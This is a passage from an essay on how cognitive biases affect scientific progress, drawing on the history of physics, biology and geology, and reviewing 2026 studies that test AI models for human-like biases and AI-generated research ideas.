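| 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

Today's value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 kilometres per second. The first four results came from different kinds of apparatus and agreed closely, but all were at least 16 kilometres per second too low. The physicist Raymond Birge had used them to recommend a standard value of 299,776 ± 4. He later noticed that the results of that period agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He concluded that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus, gets closer to that value by fixing them, and then stops looking. The applicants in Ferman and Finamor's programming test did much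 the same when they overlooked mistakes that gave the expected answer.

Radar engineers helped to expose the error. During the war they calculated distances from the travel time of radio signals, and the results did not fit. The American Carl Aslakson, who was adapting one such system for surveying, checked his equipment and calculations before he concluded that the accepted speed of light was wrong. The accepted value put a distance of 300 kilometres out by only about 17 metres, so the shared error did little damage, although it lasted for over a decade. The problem was also partly overstated precision. Birge had set aside the more scattered observations from the 1935 experiment, and Isaac points out that with all of them included, today's value lies only 1.3 standard deviations from the result.

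CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft review for a US climate research programme, adds that the error bars on recommended values of the speed of light did not include today's value for about 25 years early in the last century. This is less serious than it sounds, because such bars usually cover one standard deviation, as *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) points out about similar graphs, so even perfectly estimated bars should miss the true value about a third of the time. A miss also counts only once, even if the recommended value stays in use for many years.

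*Scientific progress goes zig-zag* also gives a simple model of how early results keep their hold. Someone estimates an average but counts each of the first nine measurements twice. After N measurements, the estimate is only as accurate as an unbiased one from

(N + 9)² / (N + 27)

measurements. For 100 measurements this comes to about 94, so the wasted share is 6 per cent. It is never more than 11 per cent, because new data dilute the old. The loss would be larger if the early measurements shared an error, as they did with light.

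Confirmation bias does not seem to be the main reason why scientists understate their measurement errors. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than five times their combined standard error about six times in ten million. They differed by that much in 2 per cent of comparisons in medicine, 2.4 per cent in particle physics and 7.8 per cent for a small set of fundamental constants. The highest rate, 12 per cent, came from exercises in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. With no expected value to confirm, these laboratories may have been overconfident, or their methods may have had faults that nobody could have foreseen.

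Bailey suggests that expectations, if anything, reduce the number of extreme results, because researchers check a surprising result thoroughly before publishing it. But this checking also produces the kind of false agreement that Birge noticed. In physics, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, though medical results don't show this pattern.

Physicists also correct their errors quickly. A new measurement in nuclear or particle physics is typically about twice as precise as the best earlier one, whereas a new medical study is typically less precise than the best earlier one, because greater precision requires enrolling more patients, which is expensive. An accepted error can therefore last longer in medicine even if doctors are no more biased than physicists.

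### Planck's remark about dead opponents

Max Planck, who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, bias could delay that acceptance by the length of a career.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 on the reception of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They traced the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal. Those who still rejected evolution at the end of the decade were on average nearly ten years older than those who had accepted it, but scientists' ages vary so widely that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon they accepted evolution. Hektoen International therefore slightly overstates the result in reporting that age had no influence on who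 accepted it. The journal also cites a study of plate tectonics in which older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

The speed of the change is further evidence against Planck's claim. Waggoner writes in *History of Evolutionary Thought* that almost all scientists who had studied the matter accepted evolution by about 1870. Too few opponents can have died in the 11 years after *On the Origin of Species* was published to explain that. Natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how evolution works, took another 50 or 60 years to win wide acceptance, long enough for a generation to die, but its critics had good arguments. For example, the Earth seemed too young for such a slow process, and physicists removed that objection only after discovering radioactivity.

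Planck may have been closer to the truth about everyday research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small fields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline.

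The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the field's central topics but drew on different literature. The number of papers they published rose most among the most-cited 1 per cent, by about 38 per cent, and did not rise in the least-cited quarter. The newcomers generally added to the existing understanding instead of overturning it.

The star's presence seems to have held back this good work, but not necessarily because anyone was biased. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, which fits their finding that the effect was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. But an outsider who expects such a challenge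 to fail may be right. The increase also overstates the gain to science, because the newcomers would otherwise have worked on something else.

Age seems to affect whether scientists try new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were especially likely to do so. Young scientists have less invested in old methods, so they would take up new ones sooner even if no one were biased.

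### Discoveries made twice and papers nobody read

In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley also worked out what the magnetic stripes on the sea floor meant. Two journals rejected his paper. Vine and Matthews published the same idea that September, so Morley lost much of the credit, but the rejections barely delayed geology.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were normal. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he described 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If most ideas occur to several people, one person's blind spot hardly matters. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce a similar pattern, using the example of 1,000 people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree.

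| Independent discoverers | Discoveries on Merton's list | Apples, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close for discoveries made by up to four people. But when chance leads two people to the same apple, it also leaves 37 per cent of the apples unpicked, so many ideas could be missed even if multiple discovery is frequent.

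A shared bias would increase the number of multiple discoveries. Suppose that all 1,000 people reach only for the 500 apples on the sunny side of the tree. About 297 apples then attract two or more people, compared with 264 when they reach for apples all over the tree, and the number that nobody picks rises from 368 to 568. Multiple discoveries can therefore be frequent because researchers crowd onto the same ideas, even while many other ideas go unproposed. Those ideas can still be discovered later, so the community loses time rather than the ideas themselves.

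Science is less likely to pass over a good idea when it has separate communities with different habits. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, retells the case of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who proposed in 1894 that wings produce lift by making air circulate around them. The leading mathematicians at Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester was an outsider and partly because they wanted exact solutions. German engineers, who accepted useful approximations, developed the theory, and the British eventually adopted it. Mabrok also argues that science as a whole has settled on frameworks that are worse than others it could have found. That may be true, but supporting the claim requires an example of a better framework, and no one can cite a framework that everyone has overlooked.

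Biologists overlooked some published discoveries for decades. Gregor Mendel reported his laws of inheritance in 1866, but their importance went unrecognized until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. This multiple discovery limited the delay caused by neglect of Mendel's paper to 34 years. Even that figure may overstate the loss, because Mendel's ratios were hard to interpret before biologists properly described chromosomes and cell division in the 1870s and 1880s.

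In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for ones that attracted little notice for years and then many citations. They found a continuous range from short delays to very long ones, rather than a few exceptional cases. Some of the most extreme cases became popular only after technology advanced. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on summarising many variables with a few became popular once computers could do the calculations, and a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular after physicists isolated graphene in 2004. Citation records can identify only the papers that were eventually noticed, so nobody knows how many equally good ones are still overlooked.

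### Whether physics took a wrong turn

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that shared biases have misled her own field for decades. She mainly criticizes the belief that the laws of nature should be beautiful. In current theory, for example, the mass of the Higgs boson is the difference between two numbers that agree in their first 14 digits. Many physicists found this coincidence ugly and expected it to have an explanation, such as supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known kind of particle. When she wrote, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator where the Higgs boson was discovered, had found no such partners.

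In *Lost in Math?*, a philosopher's review of Hossenfelder's book, Butterfield (2019) answers that being stuck is different from being lost. The existing theories have passed nearly every test, and testing their successors directly might take an accelerator the size of the Milky Way, so even physicists without biases would be short of data. Butterfield also thinks that Hossenfelder makes physicists sound more naive than they are, because those who look for beauty know that it is a fallible guide shaped by past successes. Supersymmetry may be worth studying even if it does not describe nature, as a way to understand the theories that do.

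Butterfield agrees with her about conformity. In December 2015 the collider recorded a slight excess of pairs of photons, which hinted at a new particle. Physicists posted ten papers about it within a day of the announcement and about 500 within eight months, before more data showed it was a fluke. Butterfield thinks close attention to a possible anomaly is rational in a field so short of data, but he worries about the effort this diverted from neglected problems, such as what happens when someone measures a quantum system.

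Hossenfelder names several biases that could cause this crowding, including the tendency to overrate topics that colleagues talk about, which is close to the availability heuristic. But she also describes incentives that would produce the same behaviour. Physicists on short contracts need results soon, and funders want evidence of expertise before they pay for work on a new topic. As in the dispute over Alzheimer's disease, nobody can measure how far the field has strayed from the right theory until someone finds it.

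When readers object that physics made enormous progress despite these biases, Hossenfelder rightly replies that the question is how much further it would have got without them. But the biases alone don't explain why progress in fundamental theory would have slowed since about 1980, because physicists were presumably just as biased in the 1920s. To explain the slowdown, she points to changes in how universities and governments organise research.

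### Why falling productivity proves little

The same difficulty affects an argument from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. Companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years. Across the US economy, research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

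A constant bias cannot explain such a fall. If P is the productivity that a community would have without the bias and w is the wasted share, its actual productivity is

(1 − w) × P

When w stays the same, it reduces productivity by the same proportion every year, so it does not affect the ratio between one year's productivity and another's. A community that always wastes 30 per cent of its effort makes less progress than it could, but its productivity falls over time only if P falls, for instance because researchers solve the easier problems first.

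Bias could explain the decline if it had grown worse, and it may have. Fields have become larger and more crowded, and Steimer reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that science increasingly depends on older researchers, who are less likely to replace established ideas. But the decline is too large for worsening bias to be the main cause. Even if researchers in the 1930s had wasted nothing, a 41-fold drop caused by bias alone would mean that researchers today waste nearly 98 per cent of their effort. The decline does not show that bias is harmless, though, because bias that always wasted the same large share of effort would not affect these figures.

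## Tests of AI systems for human biases and for ideas humans miss

No scientific community without cognitive biases has ever existed, so historians have nothing to compare the real one with. AI systems may not provide an unbiased comparison either, even though a machine has no pride and no favourite theory to defend. Most current systems rely on language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous body of mainly human writing, so they could pick up human errors along with human knowledge.

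### Classic bias tests

Researchers can give language models the same kinds of questions that psychologists give people. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice tests of eight biases, including availability and confirmation bias. The answers matched the biased human pattern in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. These figures are hard to interpret because a program choosing answers at random would also match the pattern some of the time.

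Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, avoided this problem by measuring how far an irrelevant change to a question moved the answers. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and each scenario had a neutral version and an altered one. Seven models, mostly from 2025, answered every version ten times at each setting. The score for a scenario is

(average answer to altered version − average answer to neutral version) / (number of options − 1)

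with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. On a scale of 11 options, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option. Four of the biases matter most for research. Two of these are new here: anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, and framing, a change of preference when the same options appear as losses instead of gains.

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
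|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Availability | −0.04 | No reliable effect |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | Opposite direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite direction in all seven models |

With only five scenarios per bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. A negative score can still reflect bias, because a model that reverses the human response to framing still changes its answer when the wording changes. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have overcorrected them.

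Training has changed these patterns before. In studies that Kraishan reviews, GPT-3, a model from 2020, made several human-like errors, and some errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. Another study found that training a model to follow instructions can introduce new biases.

In Kraishan's test, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than other models, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive judgement, so reasoning might have been expected to help. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average. Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models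 were less prone to it, and another in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of factual knowledge that resembles Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names. Models answered 2,925 questions by choosing between two scientists. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if famous names simply came up too easily. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2 per cent when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5 per cent otherwise.

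The errors seemed to come from associations between a scientist and an institution, award or field, which could override the decisive detail in the question. If those associations are strong because they occur often in the training text, the errors are related to the availability heuristic. A test designed to detect only the human form of the bias would miss them.

### Testing a guess

Wason's number task is closer to research, because the model has to choose its own evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 80 games each, with various hidden rules and up to 45 tests per game. They recorded how often a model tested numbers that did not fit its current guess about the rule.

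Wason's students whose first announced rule was wrong had chosen numbers that fitted their guess in roughly 80 per cent of tests, compared with about 36 per cent for students who were right first time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose numbers that fitted its guess in 60 per cent of tests and found 73 per cent of the rules. GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning stage, did so in 80 per cent of tests and found 11 per cent of the rules.

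When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in the model Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent. This was not because it became more critical of its guesses, since the share of tests that fitted its guess also rose, from 67 to 88 per cent. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people worked better. One is to construct an example that is opposite to the last one in some respect. Such prompts raised the average success rate of the reasoning models from 42 to 56 per cent. After further training on examples of this behaviour, it persisted without the prompt and carried over to a different discovery puzzle.

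*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in Wason's task with words, because models may have read about the original. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The models without a reasoning stage chose words that fitted their guess at the rule in 66 to 82 per cent of tests, and none solved more than 41 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2-Chat, a newer reasoning model, chose such words in 27 per cent of tests and solved 75 per cent of the games. But GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, solved 12 per cent.

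Bertolazzi and colleagues point out that testing cases that fit a guess can be useful, because such a case can refute a guess that is too broad. Their games, like Wason's, mostly lead players to guesses that are too narrow, which makes this habit look worse than it would in a mixture of problems.

### Inheriting what is popular

A model that tested its guesses perfectly could still overlook the same hypotheses as human researchers. During training, a language model learns which words are likely to follow others. Suppose that 60 per cent of papers on a problem use method A, 30 per cent use B and 10 per cent use C. A model that reproduces these proportions will suggest A six times out of ten, and one that always gives the most likely answer will suggest only A. Either model may rarely suggest method D, which nobody has tried, however promising it is. Similarly, the chemistry models trained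 on human-chosen reactions wrongly predicted failure under many conditions that chemists had avoided. Running more copies of a model helps little, because the copies miss the same ideas, as researchers with the same training do.

Gaps in the published record may also limit the hypotheses that AI models propose. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle from recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Scientists seldom hypothesise that two things are unrelated, but every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such claims because journals rarely publish negative results. If so, the cause is missing information rather than faulty judgement, and a rational person who relied on the same journals would be misled in the same way.

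The same team examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers whose abstracts reported no negative findings had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Given the timing, ChatGPT may have contributed to the rise, but other changes in publishing could have too.

Different models also tend to generate similar ideas. Bao and colleagues found that, for a given paper, hypotheses from different models without a reasoning stage were more alike than those from any other group they compared. Hypotheses from reasoning models covered a wider range, but the data could not show whether it was wider or narrower than the range of human scientists' ideas.

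*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. Each model proposed new research from the titles and abstracts of a few earlier studies closely related to a paper. Connecting separate lines of work was the main aim of 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the models' ideas. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models'.

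This difference is probably exaggerated, because the models were told to find gaps across several papers, which invites proposals to connect those papers. The comparison is also between one model at a time and thousands of researchers, and any one researcher would have a narrower range of ideas than the whole group. But that is the right comparison if thousands of researchers come to take their ideas from the same model.

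People can also reintroduce their own preferences when they choose among a machine's suggestions. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for how novel, feasible and probable they had rated each one. This preference may be partly practical, since ideas that fit a scientist's existing skills are easier to pursue, but it would still filter out many of the ideas for which a machine would be most useful.

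### Searching for ideas that people would miss

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, designed a system to find ideas that make sense but that current researchers are unlikely to have. It adapts Sourati and Evans's measure of what comes easily to a community. The system works as follows:

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a program groups similar statements into 273 recurring ideas.
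2. A coherence model learns which ideas appear together in papers, and gives high scores to combinations that resemble a real paper.
3. An availability model learns which ideas tend to appear in the same author's work, and scores how well a combination suits the best-placed of 39,791 authors.
4. The system ranks all 3.35 million possible sets of three ideas and keeps the top 300.
5. A language model turns each set into a short research proposal.

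The ranking uses the score

(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both quantities converted to a common scale. At β = 0 only coherence counts, and at β = 1 only unavailability. Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7 for their proposals.

They compared the system with two commercial language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose from the same 273 ideas. Each model made 300 choices, either in separate requests or in a single request where it could see its earlier choices. The first column of figures estimates how many truly different proposals the 300 amount to.

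| Source of 300 combinations | Effective number of distinct proposals | Share two or more ideas with another proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 250 | 8% |
| New system | 225 | 51% |
| Claude, single request | 198 | 82% |
| Gemini, single request | 183 | 94% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 94% |
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 96% |

Asking Claude for all 300 combinations at once removed most of its disadvantage by the first measure. Much of the sameness therefore came from how people normally use these models. Variety is also easy to get by choosing at random, so it matters only if the system can produce it without losing quality.

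The evidence on quality is limited. Ten people with postgraduate degrees in computing rated ten proposals from each source without knowing which source each proposal came from. Proposals from the new system and Claude both averaged 4.03, those from random combinations 3.75 and those from Gemini 3.68. The random combinations scored so well that either the language model could make almost any combination sound reasonable, or the raters could not easily tell good proposals from bad ones.

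In a larger comparison judged by another language model, the new system won 55.6 per cent of its contests, Gemini 54.4 per cent and Claude 48.9 per cent. But the judge's instructions favoured plausible ideas that offered a new way of looking at a problem, which the system was designed to find. Bao and colleagues found that the language models they tried as judges agreed only weakly with scientists. The judge in the larger comparison did better on the related task of comparing research reports, where it agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58 per cent of the time.

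Those reports came from a program that refined ten proposals from each source and ran small experiments on them. The judge ranked the new system's reports highest on average. Only two of Claude's ten proposals began with a fashionable topic, how neural networks work internally, but eight of its ten reports ended up on it, compared with none of the new system's. An AI system can therefore start with an unusual idea and return to a familiar one as it works.

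### Predicting the papers of 2025

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict real research. They rebuilt the system using only papers published before 2025, which gave 191 recurring ideas and about 1.14 million possible sets of three. Of the 10,000 highest-ranked sets, less than 1 per cent of the total, 2,424 appeared in 2025 papers. For 1,411 of these, no earlier paper had contained all three ideas.

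| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations found | Strictly novel ones found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 (35.9 times chance) | 29 (2.35 times chance) |
| 0.4 | 453 (21.4 times chance) | 40 (3.24 times chance) |
| 0.6 | 31 (1.5 times chance) | 16 (1.3 times chance) |

The system achieved its most impressive result, 35.9 times chance, using coherence alone. This shows that it can predict where researchers are already heading, which is useful but different from finding what they would miss. When it also gave some weight to unavailability, it found 11 more strictly novel combinations, a modest gain based on small numbers. At a weight of 0.6 it did little better than chance, and the 300 proposals used an even higher weight.

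However, this test cannot properly measure success at finding ideas that people would miss. A combination counts as a success only if somebody published it within a year, so an excellent idea that nobody had would count as a failure. The test also counts a trivial paper the same as an important one. Nobody has yet shown that the system's less available ideas lead to better research than ordinary ideas do.

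The study covers one young field in which many experiments need only a computer. The system can recombine existing ideas but cannot create a new basic one. It also infers from researchers' publications what they could think of, so a combination that several groups tried without success may look like one that nobody considered. A company that develops tools for finding research ideas funded the work, and two of the authors founded that company.

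### What scientists study when they use AI

Scientists have used simpler AI methods for decades, so researchers can look for the effects of these tools in past publications. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but the study cannot establish that AI caused it.

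Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper on a mathematical map, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches of 1,000 papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that AI papers led to fewer connected lines of research.

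The concentration seems to follow the supply of data, since AI use was heaviest where data were plentiful. This is the streetlight effect, and again it does not require a cognitive bias, because a scientist whose tool needs a large dataset has good reason to choose a problem that has one.

The headline figure compares papers that used AI, only 0.75 per cent of the total, with papers that did not, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that all use one family of methods might well cover a narrower range of topics than papers that use every other method. But if AI work replaces other research instead of adding to it, the narrower range will matter more as AI's share of papers grows.

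Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a short blog reply, cautions that the figures depend on context and that a narrower focus is not necessarily bad. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help scientists check results and find practical solutions.

A separate team, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), analysed 227 million scholarly works in *When AI Meets Science* and also found that research using AI clustered in fewer topics. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, where papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. They define creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness, and use citations to measure usefulness. Existing AI tools were associated mostly with unusual combinations of known ideas,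 while AI methods that researchers had adapted to their own problem were more often associated with new concepts.

These findings can all be true, because each paper may combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers together concentrate in the same few areas. They provide little evidence about more capable systems, because most of the data predate modern language models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models in which weak AI encourages scientists to do more work in familiar areas by making that work easier, while sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore.

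### A property or a design choice

On this evidence, AI systems share some human biases. The models tested showed little sign of the availability heuristic in its human form, and the best of the newer ones looked for evidence against their guesses more often than most of Wason's students did. But the models still showed anchoring, changed their answers when a question was worded differently, and proposed research ideas that followed the literature.

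Designers can reduce some of these faults, sometimes with one line of instructions, but they first have to know what to correct. They can check whether a change helped in Wason's task because the right answer is known, but there is no list of right answers for neglected research ideas. A system trained to satisfy human judges may also learn to avoid ideas the judges would overlook.

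## How far freedom from bias would speed up a machine's research

The AI systems tested so far have biases, but engineers might one day build a machine with none. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveys the advantages that minds running on computers could have over people, including faster hardware, the ability to redesign themselves, easy copying and closer cooperation. Sotala also lists human handicaps that a machine could avoid, such as shortcuts that fail in modern settings and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful. If people are biased enough towards popular or self-serving theories, Sotala writes, a mind without that bias "could be immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories".

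Sotala does not estimate how biased people are. The harms Sotala describes are mostly to individuals and the public, such as bad investments and false convictions, and the review that Gigerenzer cites found little evidence that biases harm the people who have them. In research, a machine would compete with institutions. Sotala grants that organisations can combat bias with guidelines such as peer review, but adds that they create biases of their own, such as groupthink, in which the desire to agree suppresses doubt. The weaknesses of organisations that Sotala considers largest, loss of efficiency as they grow and capture by small interest groups, are not cognitive biases.

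Other writers put less emphasis on freedom from bias or leave it out. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) includes improved rationality among several advantages of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 list of ten advantages, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, omits freedom from bias. Half of the list concerns hardware, such as speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about ten million times faster. The other half concerns software, such as the ability to copy a mind or share its memories. A commentary on Sotala published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also leaves out the advantages related to bias. It describes the rest of the case as reasonably strong, but not enough to show that machines would go on to design ever more intelligent machines.

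One can therefore expect machines to outpace human institutions without thinking that bias holds those institutions back. A machine with every human bias could still read a year's journals in an hour and run as thousands of copies, so a machine's success does not show that it succeeded because it was unbiased.

### The gain from removing bias alone

Suppose a research community needs an amount of effort E to reach some body of knowledge, and bias wastes a share w of it. The same community without the bias would need only (1 − w)E. If both work at the same rate, the unbiased community is faster by a factor of

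E / [(1 − w)E] = 1 / (1 − w)

| Wasted share (w) | Speed-up from removing bias |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

In the earlier examples of Bayes' rule, a groundless prejudice of 8 to 1 wasted three experiments in ten, so removing it would make research 1.4 times as fast. Scientists who gave each result only half its proper weight needed twice as many experiments, so correcting this would double their speed. A machine could be ten times as fast through lack of bias alone only if bias wasted nine tenths of all human research effort. Yudkowsky argues that finding a hypothesis takes most of the evidence, which would allow for losses that large, but he does not show that they occur.

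The speed-up is smaller if the machine has biases too. If they waste a share m of its effort, its advantage is

(1 − m) / (1 − w)

With w at 0.5 and m at 0.3, the machine is 1.4 times as fast, not twice. Engineers can keep building faster computers, but removing bias brings no further gain once a machine has none left. And w could be negative if scientists' biases preserve useful disagreement, as they do in some of the simulations.

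Unlike faster thinking, freedom from bias can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose scientists with the 8 to 1 prejudice need ten experiments, one after another, and each takes a month to run and another month to plan and interpret. They finish in 20 months. A machine that shares the prejudice but thinks instantly still has to wait for ten experiments to run, so it finishes in ten months. A machine that thinks at human speed without the prejudice needs only seven experiments and finishes in 14 months. A machine with both advantages finishes in seven months.

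However fast the machine thinks in this example, it can at most halve the time, because the experiments take the other half. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites in discussing computers with many processors. If a fraction f of the work can go n times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

Removing the prejudice makes research 1.4 times as fast whether the machine thinks quickly or slowly, because the prejudice wasted whole rounds of work.

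A machine's lack of bias may be hard to separate from its computing power. Sotala cites evidence that people who score higher on intelligence tests are less prone to overconfidence and some other biases, which suggests that limited mental capacity contributes to these biases. A machine might therefore avoid some biases just by having more memory and more time to think.

### When bias hides the answer

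The formula assumes that people would reach the answer eventually. If a shared bias keeps everyone from considering the right hypothesis, no amount of human effort will be enough. The wasted share then approaches 1, and the speed-up has no upper limit.

An average speed-up can understate the benefit of solving problems that biased scientists would abandon. Suppose an unbiased machine can solve each of ten problems with seven units of effort. Human scientists solve nine of them with ten units each, then spend another ten on the last one and give up. The machine solves ten problems with 70 units, while the scientists solve nine with 100, so the machine makes about 1.6 times as many discoveries per unit of effort. But if the last problem matters more than the other nine together, that figure greatly understates the machine's advantage.

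It is hard to find an idea that people would never have had. Mendel's laws and the bacterial cause of ulcers both resurfaced after being neglected. Newcomers, new instruments and rival schools all give such ideas further chances.

People can also miss an answer because they lack knowledge, as with the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disorder. A machine that had read both fields' journals might have found the link even if it had every human bias. The best evidence would be cases in which a machine solved a problem that people had failed to solve, and experts then explained why people had failed.

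### What stood in mathematicians' way

Mathematics produced many such cases in 2026. They needed no laboratory, and a program called Lean can check each step of a fully written-out proof. In each case, people may have expected the wrong answer, neglected the approach that worked, or lacked the knowledge and patience to carry it out. Cognitive bias could explain a wrong expectation or a neglected approach, but not a lack of knowledge.

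In November 2026 OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns how many edges the shortest path between two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-faced shape in any number of dimensions, can have. This matters in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed limits, because one standard method moves along such edges. An early conjecture put the maximum at n − d edges for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a polyhedron that needs about 5 per cent more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits the number of edges, which is the conjecture the models disproved.

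Researchers disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true, and they had kept working on it. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not bet either way. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried both to prove and to disprove it. Four months before the disproof, Black and Xue (2026) were studying a related question about special kinds of path in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*.

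Difficulty is the more likely explanation. Huiberts reports an AI's calculation that the smallest polyhedron in the disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have found it by trying examples. Mathematicians may still have overlooked a useful method of construction, but a bias about the answer cannot have stopped them. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a question about overlapping sets on which Kalai had started another open collaboration in 2015.

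The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension in October 2026. Here too the field had been working towards the right answer. Yang (2026) reports in DoNews's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and a closely related conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The full proof depended on a new auxiliary equation. Others may have failed to find this equation because they favoured familiar tools or because it was very hard to construct, and the proof does not show which.

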